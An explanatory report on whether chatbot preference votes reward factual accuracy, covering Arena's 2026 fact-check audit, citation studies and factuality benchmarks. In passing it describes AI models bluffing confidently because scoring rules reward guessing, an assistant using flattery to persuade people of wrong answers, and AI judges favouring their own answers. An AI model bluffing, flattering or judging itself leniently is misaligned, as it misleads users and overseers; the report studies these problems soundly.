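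Whether a preference for longer answers selects against factuality depends on how reliable the added material is. Suppose that a short answer makes 10 claims and a long one makes 20, and that each claim has a 5% chance of being false. The long answer has a 64% chance of containing at least one false claim, compared with 40% for the short one. But on average 95% of the claims in both are true, and the long answer gives the reader twice as many true claims. A preference for length then selects for more falsehoods per answer but not for a less factual model. If the ten extra claims are instead false 15% of the time, because the model knows less about the details, only 90% of the long answer's claims are true on average. Voters who prefer the long answer are then selecting against factuality, even if they only wanted a thorough reply.

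### Correctness, confidence and admitted doubt

A simple program can count words and headings, but it can't judge whether an answer sounds confident or gets its facts right. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge such traits in 10,000 English Arena conversations from June to August 2024. For each pair of answers and each trait, the model labelled which answer showed more of the trait, or that there was no difference. The researchers then compared these labels with the users' votes.

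Their measure, which they call strength, combines how often a trait differs between the answers with how often voters side with it. If the judge sees a difference in a share $r$ of the battles, and voters choose the answer with more of the trait in a share $p$ of those, then

$$\text{strength} = r\,(2p - 1)$$

Strength is 1 if the answers always differ in the trait and voters always pick the one with more of it, −1 if they always pick the one with less, and 0 if voters are evenly split.

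| Trait of the answer | Strength |
|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 0.17 |
| More verbose | 0.16 |
| More factually correct | 0.11 |
| More examples | 0.10 |
| More confident statements | 0.10 |
| Refuses to answer | −0.05 |
| Admits limitations or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| More avoidant tone | −0.07 |
| More concise | −0.09 |

Correctness was the third most favoured trait, so voters were not indifferent to truth. The table also doesn't prove that they care more about formatting than about facts. A strength of 0.11 could mean that the judge saw a difference in correctness in half of the battles and the more correct answer won 61% of those, or that the judge saw a difference in only 11% of battles and the more correct answer won all of them. The table also doesn't show whether voters prefer a well-formatted wrong answer to a plain correct one.

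Another reason for caution is that the AI judge, Gemini, picked the answer that looked more correct to it. If it missed the same polished errors as the voters, the voters would seem more accurate than they are. Findeis and colleagues compared the judge's decisions with human ones before relying on it, but *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI judges often differ systematically from people.

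Refusals and admissions of uncertainty were associated with losing votes, and confident statements with winning them, which puts careful models at a disadvantage. Some of the penalty is fair, since a refusal is useless to someone whose question the other model answered correctly. But a voter who cannot tell a correct answer from an invented one will penalise the refusal in either case.

Experts shared these preferences, but less strongly. Findeis and colleagues also studied MultiPref, a dataset in which experts, non-experts and the AI model GPT-4 Turbo judged the same 10,000 pairs of answers. The strength of the preference for verbosity was 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert judgments, 0.37 in both sets from non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. The preference for structured formatting followed the same order. Perhaps experts can judge more of the content and so rely less on simple cues.

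Some developers have evidently noticed what voters like. The version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that competed on Arena in April 2025 was experimental and differed from the one Meta released. When Findeis and colleagues compared the two versions' answers to the same prompts, the AI judge rated the Arena version more verbose in nearly every pair (a strength of 0.97) and also more enthusiastic (0.95).

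Surge AI, which sells human evaluation of AI models and so competes with Arena, gives an example of a confident error winning a vote on a question about cake pans. One model claimed that a round 9-inch pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular pan, and the other correctly said that they differ. The rectangular pan is almost twice as large, with an area of 117 square inches compared with about 64. Surge thinks the user chose the false answer because it looked more confident.

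Surge reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. This figure is hard to interpret because two people can disagree about a vote without either being wrong about a fact. Other checks have also found much less disagreement. Three experts who reviewed 100 votes from Arena's web search section agreed with the user in 68% of cases, excluding ties. Surge's example shows that a response with a plain error can win, but its review gives no reliable estimate of how often that happens. Arena has since fact-checked its votes directly.

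Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) suspect in *DR-Arena* that voters also overlook invented numbers when the writing is good. They had an AI examiner question six search models and check their replies against web pages. Voters ranked Claude Opus 4.1 above a Perplexity model, but the examiner reversed that order, partly because it penalised invented numbers. Claude's lead among voters was only five points, and the two rankings otherwise agreed, so this is weak evidence that voters miss errors in well-written replies.

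### Citations

Citations could help users catch errors they would otherwise miss. If an answer links each claim to a source, a user can more easily check, for example, what it says about a landlord's notice period. But this helps only if users open the links, or if the presence of links is a reliable sign of accuracy.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 12,652 votes from the section of Chatbot Arena for models that search the web. It added citation features to the same kind of regression that style control uses and found that answers with more citations tended to win (coefficient 0.209). For about 800 conversations, a language model also compared claims with the cited pages. Irrelevant citations helped almost as much as citations that supported the claim (coefficients 0.27 and 0.29), while citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

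Voters apparently gave almost as much credit for irrelevant citations as for ones that supported the claim. An irrelevant citation does not make a claim false, and some of the irrelevant ones that Miroyan and colleagues inspected linked to related pages that didn't quite support what the model had inferred from them. Voters also tended to reject answers that cited Wikipedia. The researchers suggest that its articles are often too broad for the question or not recent enough, which would be a sensible objection.

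A second experiment by Miroyan and colleagues is more favourable to voters. They entered two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary chat section, one with web search and one without, and hid the citations. The two versions did about equally well overall, but users preferred the one with search when they had asked for a fact. Since they saw no links, these users were responding to the content. They may have liked the answers for being more precise, with more dates, names and figures, rather than for being true.

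Researchers who vote on questions about science seem to treat citations differently. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 20,832 votes from 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training for the task. For each vote, two models received the same excerpts from scientific papers and each wrote an answer with citations. The site removed bold text and other formatting from the answers.

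| Feature | Coefficient in Search Arena | Coefficient in SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (including contradicting ones) |

In SciArena, answers received fewer votes when a citation didn't support its claim. The comparison is not exact, because Zhao and colleagues grouped irrelevant citations with contradicting ones, which may account for part of the penalty. Careless voting cannot explain why researchers gave less weight to length, since a second expert agreed with the first in 82% of the 400 battles checked. Expertise, training, plain formatting and the type of question could each have contributed, but the data do not separate their effects. Most chatbot users have none of these advantages when they ask about a lease or a drug.

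In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (August 2026), Hou, Daumé and colleagues reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes, also taking into account how many different sources an answer drew on and how much it said that its rival didn't. Drawing on a wider range of sources raised the chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points per standard deviation, but a larger total number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. Length no longer had a significant effect. The researchers who voted apparently liked answers that drew on several sources and disliked repeated citations of the same ones. The earlier finding that more citations helped slightly came from largely the same votes, so a feature's apparent effect can change sign depending on which other features the analysis includes.

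Hou and colleagues also analysed 169 judgments from a dataset called ResearchQA, made by people who had or were studying for a PhD. Again, answers were more likely to win if they used a wider range of sources, but less likely to win if they had more citations. A mismatch between the citations in the text and the list of references lowered the chance of winning by 10.1 points. Such a mismatch can be a sign of invented sources, and readers can spot it without opening any links. Even with these expert judges, length raised the chance of winning by 21.4 points.

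Developers often use AI judges as a cheap substitute for people, but the AI judges did not penalize mismatched citations as strongly as people did. Three of the four AI judges that Hou and colleagues tested on ResearchQA significantly preferred longer answers.

### Experiments on style and trust

None of these regressions can prove that a feature causes people to prefer an answer, because answers that differ in length or citations also differ in other ways. Researchers can prove this with experiments in which they change the feature themselves.

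Two experiments show that people believe an answer more when it sounds confident or is longer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) varied the length of a model's explanations and the certainty they expressed. Participants had more confidence in answers with confident wording, which is reasonable if the wording reflects how likely the answer is to be right. They also had more confidence in answers with longer explanations. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) asked participants to rate the accuracy of answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine, each shown with an indicator of high or low confidence. Ratings averaged 3.77 with high confidence and 3.62 with low confidence. Correct answers also averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, so an indicator of high confidence made an answer seem more accurate by about as much as being correct did, though both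 effects were small.

People seem to pick up some signs of truth without help. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) compared true answers, hallucinated answers and refusals. Participants rated the AI as about 10 points more confident when its answer was true than when it was a hallucination. The gap between definite answers and refusals was 46 points, so a refusal stands out far more than a hallucination.

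*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports a randomised experiment with a large sample representative of the US population. Consistent with the Search Arena votes, links and citations increased trust in AI search results, even when those links and citations were wrong or hallucinated. Participants who trusted the results more also spent less time evaluating them, so a false citation may discourage the checking that would expose it.

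Some experiments find that presentation matters less. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), neither the length nor the readability of an assistant's answers predicted how far it changed participants' minds. However, the experiment varied how personal and warm the answers were, and length and readability changed along with these, so it could not isolate their effects. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) reports that people who compared several answers trusted those with an explanation more, but that false explanations reduced their trust. This is encouraging for Arena, where voters compare two answers and may notice where they contradict each other.

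In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji deliberately wrote flaws into answers and had judges compare them. The judges, who included crowd workers, experts and AI models, rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Factual errors are harder for readers to notice than brevity or bad grammar.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of whether people learn to discount a persuasive but unreliable AI. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, which were hard enough that students in a preliminary test got only 47% right. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant and could change their answers. In the first four discussions, the assistant argued for the correct answer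 every time, half of the time or never, depending on the group. The fifth discussion tested how much participants still relied on it.

When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. People can therefore learn quickly whether an assistant they keep using is reliable, at least if the difference is extreme and the feedback immediate. The experiment with good and bad AI systems could not show this because the systems changed every round. Without feedback, participants showed no such learning. The assistant that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that had always been right, but this difference was not statistically reliable.

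The assistant was more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer than for the wrong one only if participants were already very confident in their own answer. Of the tactics Jones and colleagues examined, flattery was the most strongly associated with successful persuasion. Participants who enjoy thinking hard about problems were the hardest to persuade.

These participants were deciding what to believe, whereas voters on Arena choose between two answers and can at least compare the claims in each. Like the participants, though, Arena's voters get no feedback on accuracy.

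## What Arena found when it fact-checked its own votes

On 14 July 2026, after three years of ranking models by votes, Arena published its first systematic check of whether the models' answers were true. It also released an adjusted ranking that combines votes with fact-checks. The audit looks for errors directly, while style control adjusts for presentation that may hide them from voters. Arena said it concentrated on facts because people increasingly trust models on subjects they don't know, and because models are becoming better than people at checking facts.

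### From a battle to a factual result

Arena first draws a random sample of battles. It splits each answer into "atomic" claims, which make one point each, and keeps those that are objective, unambiguous and checkable on the web. This removes opinions and details of made-up stories, such as a character's age.

Several AI search agents then check each claim separately and estimate the probability that it is true. These estimates can be systematically too high or too low, so Arena calibrates them against claims with verified labels.

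Arena averages the probabilities within each answer and turns the difference between the two averages into a result between 0 and 1:

$$y = \sigma\left(\frac{t_A - t_B}{T}\right)$$

Here $t_A$ and $t_B$ are the average probabilities for the two answers, $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the style control formula, and $T$ is a constant that sets how much a given gap between them counts. A result of 0.5 is a tie, and 0.9 is a strong but incomplete win for A. Arena chooses $T$ so that these results vary as much as human votes do. Since most votes are all-or-nothing, many of the factual results must also lie close to 0 or 1, so a modest gap in accuracy may count as a clear win.

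Some answers contain no checkable claims, because the model refused to answer or because the user wanted a poem. Arena treats all of these as abstentions:

| Which answers make checkable claims | Result on factuality |
|---|---|
| Both | Soft win for the more truthful answer |
| Only one, and its claims are true on the whole | Tie |
| Only one, and its claims are false on the whole | Loss for the answer with the false claims |
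| Neither | None; the battle counts only as a vote |

A model can never lose on factuality by abstaining. Arena wants this part of the score to measure only the harm from confident misstatements, and relies on voters to penalize models that say nothing useful.

### Combining facts with votes

The combined ranking still gives each model one rating. Arena's software looks for the ratings $R$ that best predict the votes and the factual results together, by minimising

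$$L(R) = (1-w)\,L_{\text{votes}}(R) + w\,L_{\text{facts}}(R)$$

plus a small penalty that discourages extreme ratings. Each $L$ measures how badly the ratings predict one kind of result. If the ratings give A a probability $p$ of winning a battle and the result is $y$, that battle contributes $-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p)$, which is large when a confident prediction turns out wrong. The factuality weight $w$ is 25% by default. At 0% the ranking depends on votes alone, and at 100% on facts alone. Votes far outnumber audited battles, so the weight can have its intended effect only if each $L$ is an average over its own battles. The shortage of audited battles also tends to make ratings less certain as the weight rises.

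With only two models, and ignoring the small penalty, the best prediction is a weighted average:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = (1-w)\,v + w f$$

where $v$ is the share of votes that A wins and $f$ is A's average factual result. Suppose that A loses every factual comparison outright, so that $f = 0$. At the default weight it then needs two-thirds of the votes to draw level with B, equivalent to a lead of 120 points among voters, far more than the gap between first and fifteenth place in Arena's November ranking. A model that bad at facts could hardly stay on top, which is what Arena intended when it set the weight, but real models differ much less in factuality.

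### One battle under both criteria

Suppose the tenant from the earlier examples asks two models how much notice a landlord must give. Answer A is short and makes three claims, all true. Answer B makes ten, covering the exceptions and how to object to a notice. Nine are true, but it gives the wrong deadline for objecting. The tenant misses the error and votes for B because it is more thorough.

Suppose the search agents give every true claim a probability of 95% and the false one 5%. A's average is then 95% and B's is 86%. If $T$ is 0.05, an invented value, A's factual result is $\sigma(0.09/0.05) = 0.86$. A's vote result is 0 because it lost the vote, so at the default factuality weight of 0.25 its combined result is 0.25 × 0.86 = 0.21, and B still wins the battle comfortably. A would win only if the factuality weight were above 58%.

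The weight has more effect when voters are divided. If the two models kept writing answers like these and B won 60% of the votes, B would lead by 70 points in the ordinary ranking. In the combined ranking, A would win 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.86 = 51.5% and lead by about 10 points.

If model A had refused to answer, the factual result would have been a tie, because B's claims are mostly true. The wrong deadline therefore hurts B only against a model that also makes factual claims. For the same reason, a model that makes a few very safe claims gets a better factuality score than one that makes none.

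### What the audit found

Arena labelled more than 2 million claims from its Text Arena and its Search Arena, which is for models that search the web. Over 1.3 million of the claims came from about 130,000 Text battles, and over 700,000 came from about 40,000 Search battles. At least one answer made a checkable claim in 76% of Text battles and 88% of Search battles. Answers in the Text Arena averaged five claims, and 87% of the claims there were true. Answers in the Search Arena averaged almost ten, and 89% were true.

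An average Text battle therefore contained more than one false claim that the voter could have caught. Search answers averaged about 1.1 false claims, compared with 0.65 for Text answers, because they made twice as many claims. Arena sends questions that seem to need the web to the Search Arena, so this difference doesn't show that searching the web makes models less reliable. Models were most factual in mathematics and least factual in legal and government tasks, which include the tenant's question, but the differences between subjects were slight.

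Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' vote scores and factuality scores. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the factuality weight rose. This would happen with any two weakly related scores, so it doesn't show that voters reward falsehood. If the correlation were 0.2, for instance, a model two standard deviations above average with voters would on average be 0.4 standard deviations above average on facts. That model would lose points as the weight rose, despite being more factual than most.

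The pattern differed between developers:

| Developer | Scores as the factuality weight rises | Factuality of successive models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rise or stay level | Steady improvement |
| SpaceXAI | Rise or stay level | Good in Grok 4, much worse in Grok 4.1, better again since |
| Anthropic | Fall or stay level | About level over the past year |
| Google | Fall or stay level | About level over the past year, with the older Gemini 2.5 models still the most factual |
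| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 falls heavily | Large improvement from Muse Spark to Muse Spark 1.1, but still behind the leaders |

Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 also fell heavily, and most open-source models fell to some degree. Mistral Medium 3.5 and a preview of Tencent's Hy3 were exceptions.

The trends over time bear more directly on what votes select for. Ratings from votes rose at nearly every developer, but OpenAI was the only one whose flagship models also became steadily more factual. Google and Anthropic made models that voters liked better without making them noticeably more accurate. Some successors were even less factual than the models they replaced, according to the July audit, yet stand far higher in Arena's default ranking of November:

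| Older, more factual model | Rank by votes | Newer, less factual model | Rank by votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 160 | Grok 4.1 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | Gemini 3 Pro | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 |

The newer models were presumably better in other ways, and OpenAI's models show that a developer can improve on both measures. These three pairs are selected examples and don't establish a general rule, but they show that a developer's newer model can be less factually accurate than its older one and still be much more popular with voters.

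Comparing the two answers within each battle would test voters more directly, because it would show how often they chose the more truthful one. Arena has the data for this, but its report compares models' overall scores instead. *Feedback Forensics* made this comparison and found that voters somewhat favoured the answer that an AI judge considered more correct. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked a much smaller sample by hand. Of 50 cases, 12 had responses with factual claims, and nine of those responses contained at least one error. Most errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented books by real authors. In two cases, the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. Another user, an expert in Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. The sample is too small to estimate how often voters choose the less accurate answer.

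### What an average over claims rewards

Because factuality is averaged over claims, an answer can score higher by saying less. In the tenant's battle, the short answer gets the higher factuality score even though the long one contains three times as many true claims. This could explain some of OpenAI's advantage if its models write shorter answers and stick to safer claims, but Arena does not report factuality separately for answers of similar length.

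Arena accepts the objection and gives it as the reason for not ranking on facts alone. In Arena's view, only someone facing extremely high stakes would prefer a very short answer that is entirely true to a helpful one that is 90% true. Votes make up three-quarters of the combined score and are meant to add an incentive to be useful. Voters dislike refusals, so this discourages models from refusing to answer, but it is less effective at discouraging a model from leaving out one difficult but important point, because voters may not know that anything is missing.

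Padding can also raise an average. If answer B added ten obvious facts, such as that a tenant is a person who rents a home, its average would rise from 86% to 90.5%. A's factual result would then drop from 0.86 to 0.71, even though B would still give the wrong deadline. Since voters often like longer answers, a developer could raise both parts of a model's score by padding its answers.

Every false claim also counts the same. A wrong deadline might lead to the tenant losing their home, while a wrong year for the law's passage would do no harm, but either lowers B's average by nine points. Arena calls its fact-checking "very pedantic" and says it may not match what is most useful to people. This is its main argument for a weight as low as 25%. A low weight limits the damage from pedantic corrections, but it also reduces the penalty for dangerous errors just as much. Weighting each claim by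 the harm it could do would address this, though someone would have to judge the harm.

### How reliable the fact-checkers are

The audit relies on AI agents that make mistakes, and Arena's description of the method doesn't say how accurate they are. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a similar agent that could search repeatedly reached the right verdict on 65.3% of claims from FEVER, a standard test based on Wikipedia, and on 49.4% from FEVER 2.0, which includes claims written to defeat such systems. The agent used about nine model calls per claim. Over 714 claims, it corrected 75 wrong verdicts from a simpler system that searched only once, but got 86 claims wrong that the simpler system had got right. Arena's agents may do much better because they can search the whole web and the claims they check are more ordinary, but extra searching alone does not guarantee accuracy.

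People don't always agree on what is true either. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, had experts judge individual claims. Their agreement was only 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Most disagreements were about how strictly to apply the standard. One claim said that "most states" openly criticise the UN Security Council's legitimacy, and experts could reasonably differ on whether the evidence supported "most". No fact-checker, human or AI, could be very accurate on such claims, because the right answer depends on how strict the standard is. AI judges matched the experts' final labels moderately well.

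Fact-checkers can get even simple facts wrong. Arena's help page gives "The Eiffel Tower is 330 meters tall" as an example of incorrect information, but the statement has been correct since 2022, when a new antenna raised the tower's height from 324 metres to 330.

Errors can also occur when software extracts the claims to be checked. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) used software to extract claims from Google's AI-written search summaries, and two annotators reviewed its output for 100 summaries. The software seldom invented claims but omitted some. If Arena's software does the same, some false claims never reach the search agents.

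A ranking depends less on how many mistakes the agents make than on whether they make them equally for all models. *EAVer* (2026) singles out the false support rate, the share of false claims that a checker accepts as supported, as the most consequential error. Suppose that Arena's agents accept 20% of false claims and reject 5% of true ones. A model whose claims are 90% true would then appear to be 87.5% accurate, and one whose claims are 80% true would appear to be 80% accurate. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.5, but the order stays the same. Now suppose that the second model's false claims are more plausible, so the agents accept 70% of them. That model would appear to be 90% accurate and overtake the more accurate one. Plausible errors can thus mislead fact-checkers just as they mislead voters.

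The agents might also favour particular developers. Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that more capable judges often show more of this bias. However, researchers seem to have overstated the problem. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) corrected for a confound in earlier tests, and only 51% of the original findings remained statistically significant.

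This bias probably affects the checking of single claims against web pages less than it affects the choice between whole answers, because a bare claim carries little of its author's style. A model may still share false beliefs with other models from the same developer. Arena uses several verifiers for each claim, but its description of the audit does not name them, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's good results depend on its own models having done some of the checking.

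Arena has been more explicit about this safeguard in its Alignment Index, which ranks AI agents by failures such as acting without permission. According to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), Arena began in November to use judges from several labs and to record a failure only if a majority agreed. It also had the judges review every sampled session in full instead of relying on users to object, because it wanted to catch failures that users had not noticed. Measured failure rates rose for most models, partly because the criteria were clearer and sometimes stricter. The order of the models stayed broadly the same.

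Outsiders can check some of Arena's work. Arena's policy in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) is to publish the ranking software and a fraction of the data, and the audit came with a viewer for a sample of claims. To test whether the agents treat all developers alike, people would need to check a large random sample of claims without knowing which model made each one.

### The default ranking and newer models

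Visitors to Arena have to open the filters, then a menu called "Corrections", and select "Factuality" to see the ranking adjusted for fact-checks. They can't change how much weight the fact-checks get, although the method would allow it. The audit therefore affects users' choices only if they look for the adjusted ranking, or if developers and journalists pay attention to it.

Arena's choice of default ranking could matter a good deal. On 22 November, Anthropic had eight of the top fifteen places in the default ranking, Google had four and Meta had three. In July, these companies' models had mostly lost points or stayed level when Arena added fact-checking. OpenAI and SpaceXAI, whose models had mostly gained points or stayed level, had none of the top fifteen places.

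Fact-checks could also help voters before they choose. In February 2026, Arena (2026) tested a button that had several independent models check each claim in an answer and show how likely the claim was to be accurate. The button appeared only in one-to-one text chats, so people comparing two anonymous answers in an ordinary battle did not have it. Giving the button to a random half of those voters would show whether they ignore errors or fail to notice them.

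Many of the leading models in November came out after the audit, so the July pattern may no longer hold. Arena's changelog from the audit until late October lists dozens of new models in the Text Arena but no new factuality analysis, and neither do the release notes that Releasebot collected for November and early December. The only later result is second-hand. Daily News' *Claude Opus 5 with Max Reasoning Tops LMSYS Arena Leaderboards* reports that two settings of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 took first and second place in the Text Arena with factuality switched on. This is weak evidence because the article leaves open which model the name refers to. If the report is right, Claude Opus 5 may not follow the pattern of earlier Claude models. Several of those models were among the top fifteen by votes in November and Claude Opus 5 was not, so fact-checks may have lifted it above them.

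## Do preference rankings agree with independent factuality tests?

Arena's audit checked claims from the same conversations that users had voted on. Other organisations test factuality by asking every model the same questions and comparing the replies with known answers. If users' votes select for truth, the models they prefer should also do well on these tests. In November 2026 the same model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, led both Arena's Text ranking and AA-Omniscience, one of the main current tests of factual recall. How much this agreement means depends on how a test scores a model that is unsure of the answer.

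### AA-Omniscience and its three scores

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched *AA-Omniscience* in November 2025 (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences. The questions are meant to be so hard that only an expert would know the answer. An AI agent wrote them from authoritative publications, then revised or dropped the ambiguous ones. For example, a question about which case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law was narrowed to a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

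The models must answer from memory, without web search. They are told that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another AI model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the right figure is 24.8, a reply of 25 is partially correct and a reply of 28 is incorrect.

Let $c$, $m$, $i$ and $a$ be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers. Artificial Analysis reports three scores:

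$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+m+i+a} \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{m+i+a} \qquad \text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+m+i+a}$$

The net score runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, and an abstention costs nothing.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread, because it leaves out the questions that a model answered correctly. Suppose that two models answer 100 questions, and that each gives 20 wrong answers:

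| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20/40 = 50% | 40 |
| Model B | 20 | 20 | 60 | 20/80 = 25% | 0 |

Both models give the same number of false answers to the 100 questions, but A's hallucination rate is twice B's because A answers more questions correctly. If A correctly answered ten of the questions it now declines, its rate would rise to 20/30, or 67%, with no new mistakes. The rate measures how often a model gives a false answer instead of declining, counting only the questions it doesn't answer correctly. This is useful to know, but it is not the share of the model's statements that are false.

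A model can therefore get a very low hallucination rate even if it answers few questions correctly, as long as it declines the rest. On the first version of the test, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model of that size can hardly store many expert facts, so it must have declined nearly every question.

The net score has a similar weakness. A model that never answered anything would score 0 and rank fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested, because only three scored above zero. The most cautious model they tested still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%.

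The current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026), has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis says it removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected others and added new ones. Scores on the old and new versions are not comparable. The company has again published a sample of the questions, and across 86 models, scores on the published and secret questions correlate at 0.991.

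### Other factuality tests

SimpleQA Verified, which Google researchers released in September 2025, also tests recall of short facts. It has 1,000 questions from OpenAI's older SimpleQA test, after the researchers had removed duplicates and questions with wrong reference answers. Its main score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers among all questions, and correct answers among the questions that the model attempted. If $c$ and $i$ now stand for the shares of questions answered correctly and incorrectly, this works out as

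$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{1+c+i}$$

Model A in the table would score 0.67 and Model B 0.29. Abstaining rather than answering wrongly helps a model's F1, but less than it helps on AA-Omniscience.

The FACTS Benchmark Suite, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025, covers more of what people use chatbots for. Its four parts test whether a model can recall facts, answer questions that need a web search, stick to a document it has been given, and answer questions about images. The overall score is the average accuracy on the four parts. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 68.8%.

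Phare, from the AI testing company Giskard, tests how models respond when a user invites an error. Besides plain factual questions in English, French and Spanish, it includes questions based on a false premise and requests to assess pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Giskard found in 2025 that telling models to be brief lowered some models' resistance to hallucination by up to 20%, presumably because correcting a false premise takes space. Voters' preference for longer answers might therefore help accuracy in some conversations.

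### Why scoring rules reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by OpenAI's Adam Kalai and three co-authors, argues that models bluff partly because tests reward it. The paper traces hallucination to two stages of development. In the first, a model learns to predict text, but some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern it could learn. If the training text mentions that birthday only once, the model has little to distinguish the true date from other plausible dates. In the second, developers refine the model and compare versions by their scores on standard tests, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

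Under that rule, guessing is always the better strategy. If a model has a chance $p$ of being right, a guess earns $p$ points on average and an abstention earns none. Suppose that the test instead deducts $\lambda$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score of a guess is then

$$p - \lambda(1-p)$$

which is positive only if

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

On AA-Omniscience $\lambda$ is 1, so a model should answer if it is more than 50% sure. F1 is more lenient. A little algebra shows that a guess raises a model's F1 if its chance of being right is more than half of the model's current F1:

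| Scoring rule | A guess pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0% |
| F1, for a model that scores 0.56 | 28% |
| AA-Omniscience net score (penalty of 1) | 50% |
| Penalty of 3 | 75% |
| Penalty of 9 | 90% |

Kalai and his co-authors suggest that test questions should state a confidence threshold. For instance, a question could tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses three points. They want ordinary capability tests to adopt such rules too, arguing that a few specialised hallucination tests will have little effect if dozens of others still reward bluffing.

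OpenAI compared two of its own models on SimpleQA to show how ranking by accuracy can favor a model that makes more errors. The older o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and only 26% wrong, because it abstained on 52%. AA-Omniscience subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, so o4-mini would score −51 on its scale and GPT-5-thinking-mini −4.

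The argument explains an incentive but doesn't prove that scoring rules cause most hallucinations. Still, developers seem able to change a model's tendency to bluff separately from its knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy.

A preference vote can be seen as another scoring rule, in which the penalty for a wrong answer depends on how often voters detect errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an answer wins 60% of its battles if the voter detects no error and 10% if the voter detects one, and that an abstention, which voters tend to dislike, wins 30%. If voters detect 10% of errors, even a wrong answer wins 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10% = 55% of the time, so a model should never abstain. If they detect 80%, it should guess only when its chance of being right is above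 25%. Under these assumptions, votes reward guessing more than AA-Omniscience does, even when voters detect 80% of errors.

### Giskard's comparison in 2025

Giskard published the first hallucination results from its Phare benchmark in April 2025. It reported that the models at the top of Arena's preference rankings were not necessarily the most resistant to hallucination, and warned that optimising for user experience can reduce accuracy. Its paper on the benchmark covers 17 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

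Giskard found that a high preference rank doesn't guarantee factuality, which could be true even if the two were strongly correlated. The finding therefore doesn't show that users prefer models that make things up, though people have since cited it as evidence of that. Giskard also tested only seventeen models, which developers have long since replaced. It sells tests for factual failures, so it had a commercial reason to stress the gap between preference and factuality.

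### The two rankings in November 2026

Four models appear both among the leaders on AA-Omniscience v1.1 and in the top fifteen of the Text Arena on 22 November. Artificial Analysis's summary of the leaders omits some of their scores, but the missing ones can be calculated or bounded using the three formulas. For instance, Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so it must have answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly.

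| Model | Place on Arena (rating) | Net score | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 (1,527) | 54 | about 59% | about 5% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 (1,520) | 46 at most | under 49% | 2–4% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 (1,507) | 48 | 66% at most | 18% at most | 53% at most |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9 (1,502) | 46 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% |

Some settings differ. For example, Arena's entry for Claude Opus 5.5 uses high effort, while the net score is for maximum effort.

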